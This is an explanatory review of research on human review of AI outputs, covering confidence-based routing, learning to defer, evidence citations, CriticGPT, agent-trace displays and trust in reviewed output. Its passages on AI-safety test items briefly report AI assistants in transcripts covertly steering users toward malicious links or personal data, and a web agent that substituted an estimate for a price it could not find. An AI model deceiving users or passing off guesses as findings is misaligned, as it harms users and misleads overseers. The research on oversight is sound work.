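Checking a well-chosen part of an AI's output can improve accuracy more than checking all of it, but in recent experiments the gains have been small. This method, called *routing*, usually sends a person the outputs for which the AI reports low confidence and lets the rest through without review. The Swedish mammography trial similarly used AI risk scores to decide which scans needed a second radiologist.

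Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 outputs right. Its confidence score is below 0.8 on 200 outputs, of which 120 are right, and 0.8 or higher on the other 800, of which 780 are right. A reviewer corrects 40% of the wrong outputs and introduces errors into 5% of the right ones.

| | Review all 1,000 | Review the 200 with low confidence | Review 200 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the reviewer sees | 100 | 80 | 20 |
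| Errors fixed | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 45 | 6 | 9 |
| Final accuracy | 89.5% | 92.6% | 89.9% |

Reviewing every output makes the set slightly worse, but reviewing only the fifth with the lowest confidence makes it clearly better. To break even, the reviewer would have to fix 45% of the errors in the full set but only 7.5% of those in the low-confidence outputs, where there are fewer correct outputs to spoil for each error. Errors also make up 40% of the low-confidence outputs, compared with 10% of the full set, which may help if people miss rare errors more often than common ones.

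Routing by confidence score does better than the random column only if the score helps identify the wrong outputs. Reviewers also need to be right where the AI is wrong. A reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the AI will fix few of the 80 errors, even if the rule finds them all.

### Why different mistakes help

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) worked out how much two judges gain by pooling their answers. People and image-recognition networks labelled 4,800 images with varying amounts of added visual noise. The networks gave a probability for every possible label. Each person picked one label and rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

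The statistical model supposes that each judge has a hidden score for every label. The right label tends to score higher, but the scores are noisy, and two judges' scores may err in the same direction. The model treats both answers as evidence and calculates which label is most probable. For two equally skilled judges, the result simplifies to:

skill of the pair = skill of one judge × √(2/(1 + *ρ*))

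Skill here is the average gap, in standard deviations, between the scores of right and wrong labels, and *ρ* is the correlation between the two judges' scores. If *ρ* is 1, the second judge adds nothing. If each judge alone is right on 80% of two-choice questions, together they would be right on about 88% if *ρ* were 0, 84% if it were 0.4 and 82% if it were 0.7.

Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of around 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with roughly 0.7 between two people or two networks. So pairing a person with a network of similar skill should help more than pairing two people or two networks. Skill still matters, since pairing a person with AlexNet, an old and weak network, did not always beat a pair of people.

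(Complementarity in this study means that a person and a network outperform both two people and two networks, which is a different test from human-AI synergy.)

### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold is based only on how likely the AI is to be wrong. It is better to consider whether the person is more likely than the AI to be right. In *learning to defer*, a program learns this from examples. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier, which answers, together with a *rejector*, which determines when to pass the case to an expert. The training data include samples of the expert's decisions, so the rejector can learn where the expert is weak.

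*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets the problem out by adding "defer" to the list of possible answers and putting a price on it. The price can include both the expert's errors and a fixed charge for consulting them. If a wrong answer costs 1 whoever gives it, and consulting the expert costs *β*, the program should defer when:

chance that the expert is wrong + *β* < chance that the AI is wrong

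If the AI has a 30% chance of being wrong and the expert has a 20% chance, the program should defer to the expert when *β* is 0.05 but not when it is 0.15. It should never defer a question that the expert is more likely than the AI to get wrong, even if the AI's confidence is very low.

The weakness of the standard approach is that it doesn't account for changes in how experts perform. People improve with practice and answer differently after seeing an AI's suggestion, so a rule based on how reviewers performed last year may no longer fit.

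### A test on nine kinds of material

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on 1,886 items from nine sources. The items included graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles, questions about long stories, factual questions that need a web search, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. More than 420 people recruited online answered without seeing the AI's answer, and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each item 20 times.

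In this design, the program uses either the AI's answer or the majority answer of several people, rather than having people edit the AI's answer. The arithmetic of review still applies, and the correction rate is people's accuracy on the items the AI gets wrong.

The researchers dropped one set of factual questions because the AI got 98% of them right. They fitted their routing rules on 40% of the remaining items and tested them on the other 952. People scored 49.9%, the AI alone scored 68.9%, and the best routing rules scored 69.3%, a gain of about four items over the AI alone. The researchers estimated that the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it can't show that routing helped.

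People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, which limited what any rule could have added. The rules captured less than a twentieth of that possible gain. On the deception transcripts, the AI's confidence did not help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-5-mini's *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, was about 0.5. A coin toss would score the same, and a perfect signal would score 1. On one set of transcripts, the model was wrong about 40% of the time with high confidence.

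People and the AI made quite different mistakes on those transcripts. In one set, people noticed when an assistant was steering a conversation towards getting a researcher's email address, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats such as suspicious links. Xu and colleagues suggest routing by the kind of threat instead of by confidence.

### Showing people the AI's two best guesses

For the items on which the AI was least confident, Xu and colleagues also showed participants the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 test items, the accuracy of individual answers rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. The accuracy of majority votes rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

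Most of the gain came on items the AI got right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On items the AI got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance, and participants still adopted an AI suggestion 61% of the time. Routing is meant to get errors corrected, so help that mainly leads people to accept the AI's correct answers does little for that purpose.

In another version, the AI split each item into smaller questions and asked people for help with those it was unsure about. This seemed to help with factual questions that need several lookups in a row, but the method failed on all 17 deception items. In one transcript about gardening, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link. The AI split the transcript into ten questions about weeds, groundcover and cats, but didn't ask whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

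All the participants were lay people. Experts would probably have done better on the science questions, where the participants scored 44% and the AI 68%. A stronger model, though, would leave fewer errors to correct. Some items came from public tests that GPT-5-mini may have seen in training, so its scores could overstate how well it would do on new work.

### Where routing worked

Routing did produce synergy in an earlier study of fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and a second AI judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The second AI split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed with the most common verdict.

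The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences and the majority vote of several people on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Replacing the AI's answers with people's verdicts on those 280 sentences corrected a net 30 and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the threshold because it did well on these same sentences, which inflates the result a little, but replacing the AI's answers below a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

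| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, all items | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People, all items | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI alone, low-confidence items | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People, low-confidence items | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| With routing, all items | 89.3% | 69.3% |

The two rows about low-confidence items explain most of the difference. In fact-checking, sentences that were hard for the AI were much easier for people, who could search the web and judge what they found. In the mixed set of tasks, items that were hard for the AI were usually hard for people too. Xu and colleagues' results support this explanation. Their best routing rules added roughly four right answers, three of them on the factual search questions, where accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.3%. This matches the 1.6-point gain that Jain and colleagues found, but it is based on only 180 items.

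Jain and colleagues gave separate groups nine kinds of assistance with the low-confidence sentences. Only one kind, showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or verdict, was detectably better than no help. It raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did no detectable harm where the AI was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% where the AI was right, but where it was wrong, people did worse than with no help.

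Routing reached 91.3% with majority votes from people who saw only the evidence. Some of that last gain may have come from practice, because the comparison ratings came from an earlier round and the same people could take part again. In a later round, unaided individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and routing without assistance reached 90.3%. Showing people the evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and showing them the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that complementarity between people and AI changes over time.

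### A larger test with stronger models

Several of the same researchers tried again with tasks chosen so that both people and AI could contribute. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 3,957 items on topics such as unsafe actions by AI agents, deception, bias and factual accuracy. They gathered answers from 416 people and two models, Sonnet and Gemini.

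People scored 62.5% and Sonnet 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, while Sonnet was right and people wrong on 15.5%. Sending each item to whichever would get it right would therefore have raised the score to 78.0%. A second AI could not have replaced the people entirely. On the test items, a perfect choice between Sonnet and Gemini would have scored 74.9%, compared with at least 78.1% for a perfect choice between a person and either model.

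Real routing rules captured almost none of this. The team tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even with the best rule for each combination chosen in hindsight, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of people or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. That is a demanding comparison, because an organisation may not know in advance which is better at a given task. But with more than ten points to gain, a good confidence measure should have beaten it easily.

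The signals were somewhat informative, with the models' stated confidence reaching an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. But when people and AI are almost equally accurate, a rule that only roughly identifies the AI's errors will replace many right answers along with the wrong ones. The team also tried the earlier idea of routing by content, using a language model to decide which items suited people. This found more of the AI's errors than one of the confidence measures did, but it also overrode more right answers.

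On items that Sonnet got wrong, participants who saw up to three of its candidate answers were 20.6% accurate, compared with 36.7% for people without help. The way people were assigned to these conditions doesn't prove that seeing the answers caused the difference, but the size of the gap is worrying. If reviewers start to repeat the AI's mistakes, a routing rule that relies on them will yield fewer good corrections.

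The opportunity may also be smaller in ordinary work, because the team excluded tasks on which a model scored 70% or more in screening, and many organisations use AI for tasks it does much better than that.

### Cases unlike the training data

People might be expected to help most on unfamiliar cases. In the earlier example of an AI that is right on 95% of familiar cases and 70% of unfamiliar ones, reviewing everything lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points. Reviewing only the unfamiliar cases, a tenth of the total, would raise it by 0.85 points. But the rule for choosing what to review has to recognise those cases, and an AI's confidence may be just as high on them as on the rest.

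*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) was an early test of how people perform with AI help on cases unlike the AI's training data. In randomised experiments on three prediction tasks, results differed clearly between these cases and ones that resembled the training data. Interactive explanations made the AI seem more useful but improved performance little, and may have reinforced people's own biases. The study predates today's language models, so it is now mainly useful for its design, which reports results for familiar and unfamiliar cases separately.

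The image experiment by Steyvers and colleagues is more encouraging. Pairs of a person and a network had their biggest advantage on very noisy images. But the researchers had trained some of the networks on noisy images to varying degrees, so the noise was not always absent from the training data.

Newer studies test whether the routing rules are robust, not whether people can correct a model's errors on material absent from its training data. Shi and colleagues left two of their eight sets of items out of the data used to fit the rules, to see whether the rules would carry over to new tasks, and found no consistent gain across tasks. Whether people help on unfamiliar material has become harder to study, because outside researchers seldom know what was in a large language model's training data. The deception transcripts are perhaps the closest recent substitute for such material. People did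 add something there, but the AI's confidence did not indicate when to ask them.

### How good is the reviewer on the cases they get?

An organisation that plans to route outputs to people needs to know how often those people will get them right. Chatrath and colleagues express the reliability of the whole system as:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted outputs + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

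They let an organisation either measure the success rate or state its assumptions openly, but stress that the rate can depend on the routing rule, because the rule deliberately sends people unusual cases. The fact-checkers, for example, were right on 80.6% of all sentences but only 71.3% of those that routing would have given them.

In a case study, 16 AI systems answered 750 questions about patients' records. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Meeting a target of 76% reliability, however, required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only rule that met the target for its answers was to review all of them.

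These figures assume that reviewers succeed 90% of the time, which nobody measured. Sonnet 5 would still meet the target at 68%, but GPT-5.4 would need about 81%. Before relying on its reviewers, an organisation could test whether they reach these rates.

### Errors that reviewers never see

Reviewers can correct only the errors that the routing rule sends them. If the rule sends them half of the errors and they fix 60% of those, they correct 30% of all errors.

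The share of outputs sent for review can depend heavily on technical details that reviewers may know nothing about. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable variations of the instructions and settings. Accuracy, measured against human coders' labels, varied only from 68.2% to 70.3%. But a rule that flagged every output with a score below 0.99 would have sent reviewers 41.0% of the outputs under one variation and 0.9% under another.

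Under the default settings, the rule flagged 36.0% of outputs for review, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6%. About two thirds of the errors would have reached a reviewer. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the rule flagged only 0.9% of outputs, and almost every error would have gone through, although this version could also truthfully be described as having a person check uncertain outputs. The cause may be a technical flaw, since the program sometimes read the score before the model had given its final answer. The study used no real reviewers, so it measures only what they would have seen.

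Sending reviewers only the outputs on which several versions of a model disagree would also miss errors. In Yorke's experiment, all eight versions agreed on the label for each of 908 questions, but 191 of those labels differed from the human coders'. Some of the coders' labels may be debatable, but reviewers would not have seen any of those 191 questions. If people also checked a random sample of the outputs that skip review, an organisation could at least estimate how many errors the rule misses.

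## What helps a reviewer find errors?

Reviewers find errors more easily when software gives them something they can quickly check an output against, such as the line in a court file that a claim is based on. An explanation of why the AI chose its answer often helps less, because it can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Explanations that persuade

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. In earlier studies, the AI was much more accurate than people. Explanations had brought people closer to its accuracy, but they could have matched it by accepting all its answers. The researchers therefore chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence, and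 some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for reviews and a short written argument for test questions.

People with AI did better than either alone on all three tasks. On beer reviews, people scored 82%, the AI 84%, and people with the AI 89%. Adding explanations made no significant difference on any task, and explanations generally raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Explanations a researcher wrote by hand did no better, although participants tended to rate them as more useful.

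Overall accuracy can hide this kind of harm. An AI that is right 84% of the time gives about five right answers for every wrong one. If an explanation lowers the spoiling rate by 1 percentage point and the correction rate by 5, accuracy barely changes, but reviewers let more of the AI's errors through.

Book reviews were an exception, where explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on that task, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing a few of them.

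The researchers also showed participants the case for the AI's second choice whenever the AI's confidence was low. Participants then agreed with the AI less often, but they weren't significantly more accurate.

### Explanations that save work

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports a more encouraging result. In five studies, 731 people had to find which of a maze's four exits was the real one. A simulated AI, whose accuracy was usually 80%, suggested an exit. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

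In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route didn't detectably change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced this overreliance and seemed to raise overall accuracy. Written directions ("left, up, right") didn't help, presumably because they took so much work to follow on the maze. In another version, the highlight turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people tried it.

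Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Suppose a right answer earns a bonus and checking always reveals the right answer. If the AI is right 80% of the time, checking is worth a fifth of the bonus on average, or 10 cents for a 50-cent bonus and 0.2 cents for a 1-cent bonus. When the researchers offered these two bonuses, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions for the larger one. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, checking for a 50-cent bonus would be worth only half a cent. Checking therefore needs to take less effort as AI improves, or people will have less reason to do it.

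(Bonuses did little for the people who checked emissions figures or researched questions about law and surgery. Solving a maze mostly takes patience, so paying for effort may work better there.)

The review and maze experiments may have had different results because their explanations saved people different amounts of work. Someone can confirm a highlighted maze route by seeing that it crosses no walls, but a careful person who sees "delicious" highlighted in a beer review still has to read the whole review to know whether the writer liked the beer. In a sample of Bansal and colleagues' participants who had seen explanations, only about 5% described using them to check the AI's reasoning.

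The maze experiment was a favourable test because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. But a language model can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. Guideline G11 recommends giving users access to an explanation, but a product can follow the guideline without making any answer easier to check.

### Making people think first

If people skip checks to save effort, designers can try to make them put the effort in. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements. The researchers compared ordinary explanations with three *cognitive forcing* designs, in which participants answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see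 it.

| Share who picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got right (calculated from the rows above) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing more than tripled the rate at which people corrected the AI's errors, but they still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI. Forcing didn't significantly change overall accuracy, apparently because people also followed correct suggestions slightly less often. Both groups with AI were well below the 75% accuracy they would have reached by accepting every suggestion.

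The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short delay. In the 2026 diagnosis trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first scored no higher than those who saw the AI's analysis first. Deciding first is also impractical for many kinds of review. For example, if a doctor must write a reply before seeing the AI's draft, the draft no longer saves the doctor the work of writing one.

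Participants found the forcing designs more complex than ordinary explanations. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The drop in preference for forcing was significant only among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Their average rating for wanting to use the system often was 3.44 out of 5 with forcing and 3.75 with ordinary explanations. This group also seemed to benefit most from forcing. When the AI was wrong, they chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement for 11% of meals with forcing, up from 2% with ordinary explanations. For everyone else, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

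Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. That would annoy reviewers less, but the software would need to identify when the AI is likely to be wrong, and the confidence scores used for routing are often a poor guide to this.

### Following an agent's steps

An AI agent that browses the web for several minutes leaves a long record of its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined how people check such records. Amershi, the lead author of the 2019 guidelines, co-wrote the paper. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser.

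In the first study, participants used the existing display, which lists every step with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

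The second study tested three shorter displays on finished tasks. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list also took the longest to review. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page, and a flowchart mostly shows the plan. Each display was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference in these rates.

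For the third study, the team added the list to the full record and linked each item to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one.

| | Old display | New display | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
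| Average confidence when they missed an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Participants made two more correct judgements out of 48 with the new display. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the two extra came from rejecting fewer correct answers. So the new display may have helped people catch errors faster, but it didn't help them catch more.

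The study had so few participants that even the larger effects are uncertain. The confidence interval for the time saved on caught errors includes zero (−1.54 to 0.12), and the one for confidence only just excludes it (0.01 to 1.88). Still, greater confidence in wrong answers would be a serious side effect. The new display put a green tick beside each requirement marked as met in the agent's record, even if the record was wrong, and the researchers suspect that these ticks made people too confident. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand, but a commercial product would probably have an AI write them, which could add errors.

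### Links to the evidence

Citations had better results in a study of *default judgments*, which courts can grant when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County reviews up to 30,000 requests a year in debt collection cases, spending about four minutes on each. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026) audited 188 granted judgments. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and another 10% had defects that should have led to a smaller award.

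The team built an assistant that checks each case against seven legal requirements. A language model first extracts relevant quotations and tables from the case file. The program then searches the file for each one and discards any it can't find. The model makes its recommendation on whether the case meets the requirement only after this check, and links to the exact passages. This order prevents the assistant from citing invented text, though it can still misinterpret a real quotation.

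In the experiment, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without the assistant. Those who had it were 5.3 points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time.

| | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim was in time | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
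| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |
| Average of all seven requirements | 88% | 93% | 94% | 26% |

Most of the improvement is augmentation. The review gain was only about one point and could be due to chance. But to break even with an AI this accurate, reviewers have to correct its wrong answers at about 13 times the rate at which they spoil its right ones, and the students did at least that. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but accepted some on questions that students working alone got right.

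Much of the gain came from students with the assistant rejecting fewer valid claims. Defect detection improved most clearly for requests that didn't match the complaint. Students caught 17 of the 18 with the assistant and 11 without it.

The biggest time savings were on requirements that normally involve searching many pages for one fact. A case file averages about 55 pages, so finding a date takes much longer than confirming it on a highlighted line. Summaries take longer to check, because the reader has to find the relevant passages to judge accuracy and read the whole document to judge completeness. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the time they took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

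The default-judgment study had no version of the assistant without citations, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from them. A reviewer can use a citation to confirm that a document contains a sentence, but not that no other page contradicts it. The students were new to this work and had up to ten minutes per case, so the results may differ for experienced court staff with less time. The team plans a year-long study at the court.

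### A second AI as critic

Another approach is to have a second AI look for errors and tell the reviewer what it finds. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test by OpenAI, which trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on particular lines of code. For most of the training data, paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then rated critiques of the altered code.

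CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than programmers working alone, even though the programmers spent a median of 50 minutes on each example. It also reported more bugs that didn't exist and made more trivial complaints. When programmers started from CriticGPT's comments, they wrote more thorough reviews than programmers working alone and caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT. They raised false alarms less often than CriticGPT but more often than programmers working alone.

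The programmers often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own, so they were mainly reviewing the critic. This kind of review usefully removes false alarms, but a reviewer who only filters a list of suspected bugs won't find any that are missing from it.

False alarms become a bigger problem when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 programs have a bug, and a critic flags 80% of the buggy programs and 20% of the others. It flags 40 programs correctly and 190 incorrectly, so more than four out of five flags are false. A reviewer who believes the false flags will waste time and may break working code.

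CriticGPT also had less success with hard competition problems. Programmers had 20 minutes to pick the working solution from a pair without running the code, and critiques from an early version of the critic didn't significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic did too little computation, since it wrote only one critique while ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a working solution. Another reason could be that the critic shared weaknesses with the closely related model that produced the competition bugs, whereas people had written the bugs in the main test.

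CriticGPT is now several generations old, and it is unclear from newer experiments how much this kind of assistance helps. In the 2025 experiment by Recchia and colleagues, AI-written questions made people more sceptical of right answers but not of wrong ones. In the 2026 diagnosis trial, the AI could criticise both its own diagnoses and the doctor's, but the researchers didn't test this criticism separately from the rest of the system.

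### What the better designs have in common

The most successful designs let reviewers check an output against something other than the AI's argument for it, such as the walls of a maze or the text of a court filing. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, the AI's search results and quotations helped people at first, but adding its reasoning and verdict led them to miss more of its errors.

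Several of the designs also had reviewers consider one legal requirement, one assumption or one line of code at a time, instead of making one broad judgement. A checklist based on the task can draw attention to something the AI left out, which highlights and citations usually can't do.

It probably matters who fills in the checklist. In the court study, legal experts wrote the requirements and the students decided whether each case met them. Students without the AI had the same list and rejected more defective cases than the court had, perhaps partly because of the list. In the final agent study, the boxes were already ticked when participants saw them, and those who missed errors became more confident.

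## Does human review make people trust AI outputs, and should it?

People are more willing to use an AI's output if they can change it, but correcting its mistakes may make them trust it less. People who only receive the output may not be reassured to learn that a person checked it, and they usually can't know whether the check improved it.

### Adjusting a forecast

In the survey experiment on editable slides, people expected to trust a product more if they could edit its suggestions. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested what people do when money is at stake. *Algorithm aversion* is people's tendency to avoid a forecasting formula after learning that it makes mistakes, even if their own forecasts are worse.

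In the first study, 288 people used nine facts about each of 20 high-school students to predict the student's percentile rank on a maths test. A statistical model made the same predictions, and participants knew its average error was 17.5 percentiles. Most had to choose in advance whether their bonus of up to $5 would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. The second study repeated this with 816 people online.

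| What people could do with the model's forecasts | Chose the model, first study | Chose the model, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Use them unchanged | 32% | 47% |
| Replace 10 of the 20 | 73% | – |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

An adjustment of 2 percentiles hardly matters when the model is off by 17.5, so people seem to have wanted some control but not necessarily much. Those allowed 2 percentiles didn't even use them all, and changed the forecasts by 1.3 on average. (The effect isn't peculiar to algorithms. In a further experiment, being able to make small adjustments raised the share who would rely on another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%.)

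People who could adjust the model were more accurate than those who couldn't, because more of them used it. The third study tested the effect of the adjustments themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned 818 people to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or change them freely. In the first round, people who could change the forecasts freely were less accurate than the untouched model, and people who could make limited adjustments did about as well as it did, so the review gain was negative or close to zero. Yet people who could make changes were more satisfied, and had more confidence in the model relative to themselves, than people who couldn't.

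When participants then chose a method for a second round, 30% of those who had been able to make changes chose the unmodified model, compared with 12% of those who had already used it unmodified. The comparison is a little unfair, because the second group had made no forecasts of their own and hadn't seen how inaccurate theirs might be.

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that it may be worth letting people make some forecasts worse if they would otherwise refuse to use the model. That makes sense when the alternative is unaided judgement. In the second round, people who relied on their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with 17.9 for those who made limited adjustments to the model's forecasts. But an organisation that can use the model's forecasts unchanged has no need to accept this loss of accuracy.

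### Correcting obvious mistakes

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found instead that asking people for feedback reduced their trust in the system. They showed 153 people 90 images in which a simulated AI had drawn boxes around human faces, with mistakes in 18 of them. Everyone judged whether the AI had marked each image correctly. About half also had to fix the mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from these corrections.

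The people who fixed the system's mistakes trusted it less and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same over the session. The effect on trust was small, with a generalized eta squared of 0.049, or slightly under half a standard deviation. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing a mistake makes it more memorable, since wrong images took work while correct ones needed only a glance.

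The finding has not held up well. In an expanded version, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, kept two of the original groups and added two more, to separate the work of correcting from the belief that the system was learning. Among the 107 participants, trust did not differ significantly between those who fixed mistakes and those who only reported them, and the difference in estimated accuracy narrowly missed significance. People who fixed mistakes were more inclined to think that the system had got worse, although its accuracy had stayed at 80%. The researchers still summarise their results as a loss of trust, but the trust ratings in this experiment don't show one. (With fewer participants than in 2020, it could have missed a small effect.)

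### Control and attention

Honeycutt and colleagues propose that corrections damage trust when there is only one right answer, but not when they express an opinion. They tested this with 144 online workers and 94 students, who reviewed a program that labelled textbook passages as history or computer science. The program highlighted the five words that had influenced it most, and some participants could choose better ones. There is no single correct list, so choosing words is more like teaching the program an opinion than correcting an error. This feedback neither lowered nor raised trust. Participants came to think that the program was improving, whether or not they gave it feedback, although it wasn't.

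But another group in these experiments corrected only the labels, which were clearly right or wrong, and this didn't lower their trust either. So subjectivity can't be the whole explanation. Changing a label from "history" to "computer science" may take too little effort for people to remember the mistake.

Control over the result probably explains more of the contrast with the forecasters. The forecasters' changes directly altered the forecasts that determined their pay, and they had chosen to use the model. The people drawing boxes had to fix every mistake and had no use for the corrected image. Forecasters also couldn't see which forecasts were wrong while adjusting them, whereas a box around a tree is an obvious error. The two studies also measured different things, and someone may have a low opinion of a model but still prefer it to their own guesses.

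Neither team varied control and the visibility of errors separately. A doctor editing an AI-drafted reply controls what the patient receives and may also see the AI's mistakes, so the doctor's trust could rise or fall. Lower trust could be useful if remembering past errors keeps a reviewer looking for new ones.

### Telling readers that a person checked

Labelling news as AI-generated tends to make readers trust it less, even if the content is accurate. One proposed reason is that readers assume nobody supervised the AI. If that is right, telling them that a person checked the article should make them trust it more.

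The most relevant experiment doesn't support the idea that human review makes people trust AI outputs. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) asked 40 people to read short articles from fictional news outlets. Each article had no disclosure, one line about the use of AI, or a detailed note. The detailed note described what the AI had done, stated that a journalist or editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

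Only the detailed note lowered trust and made readers less willing to subscribe. Articles with a one-line disclosure scored about the same as those with none. Yet about two thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed note. People can want information that makes them like a product less, so a newsroom that relied on a survey of preferences would expect the wrong effect on subscriptions.

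Readers also asked to see an article's source more often when there was a disclosure, especially a detailed one. Their main reason was interest in the topic, followed by trust. Still, readers who look at the source depend less on the newsroom's checking. Prajod and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which listing an article's sources reduced the loss of trust from an AI label. Readers may be more reassured by evidence they can inspect than by a promise that someone else has inspected it.

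The experiment can't isolate the effect of the sentence about review, because the detailed note also drew attention to how much the AI had done. To isolate it, researchers would have to vary only that sentence. Forty people are also too few to detect a small benefit.

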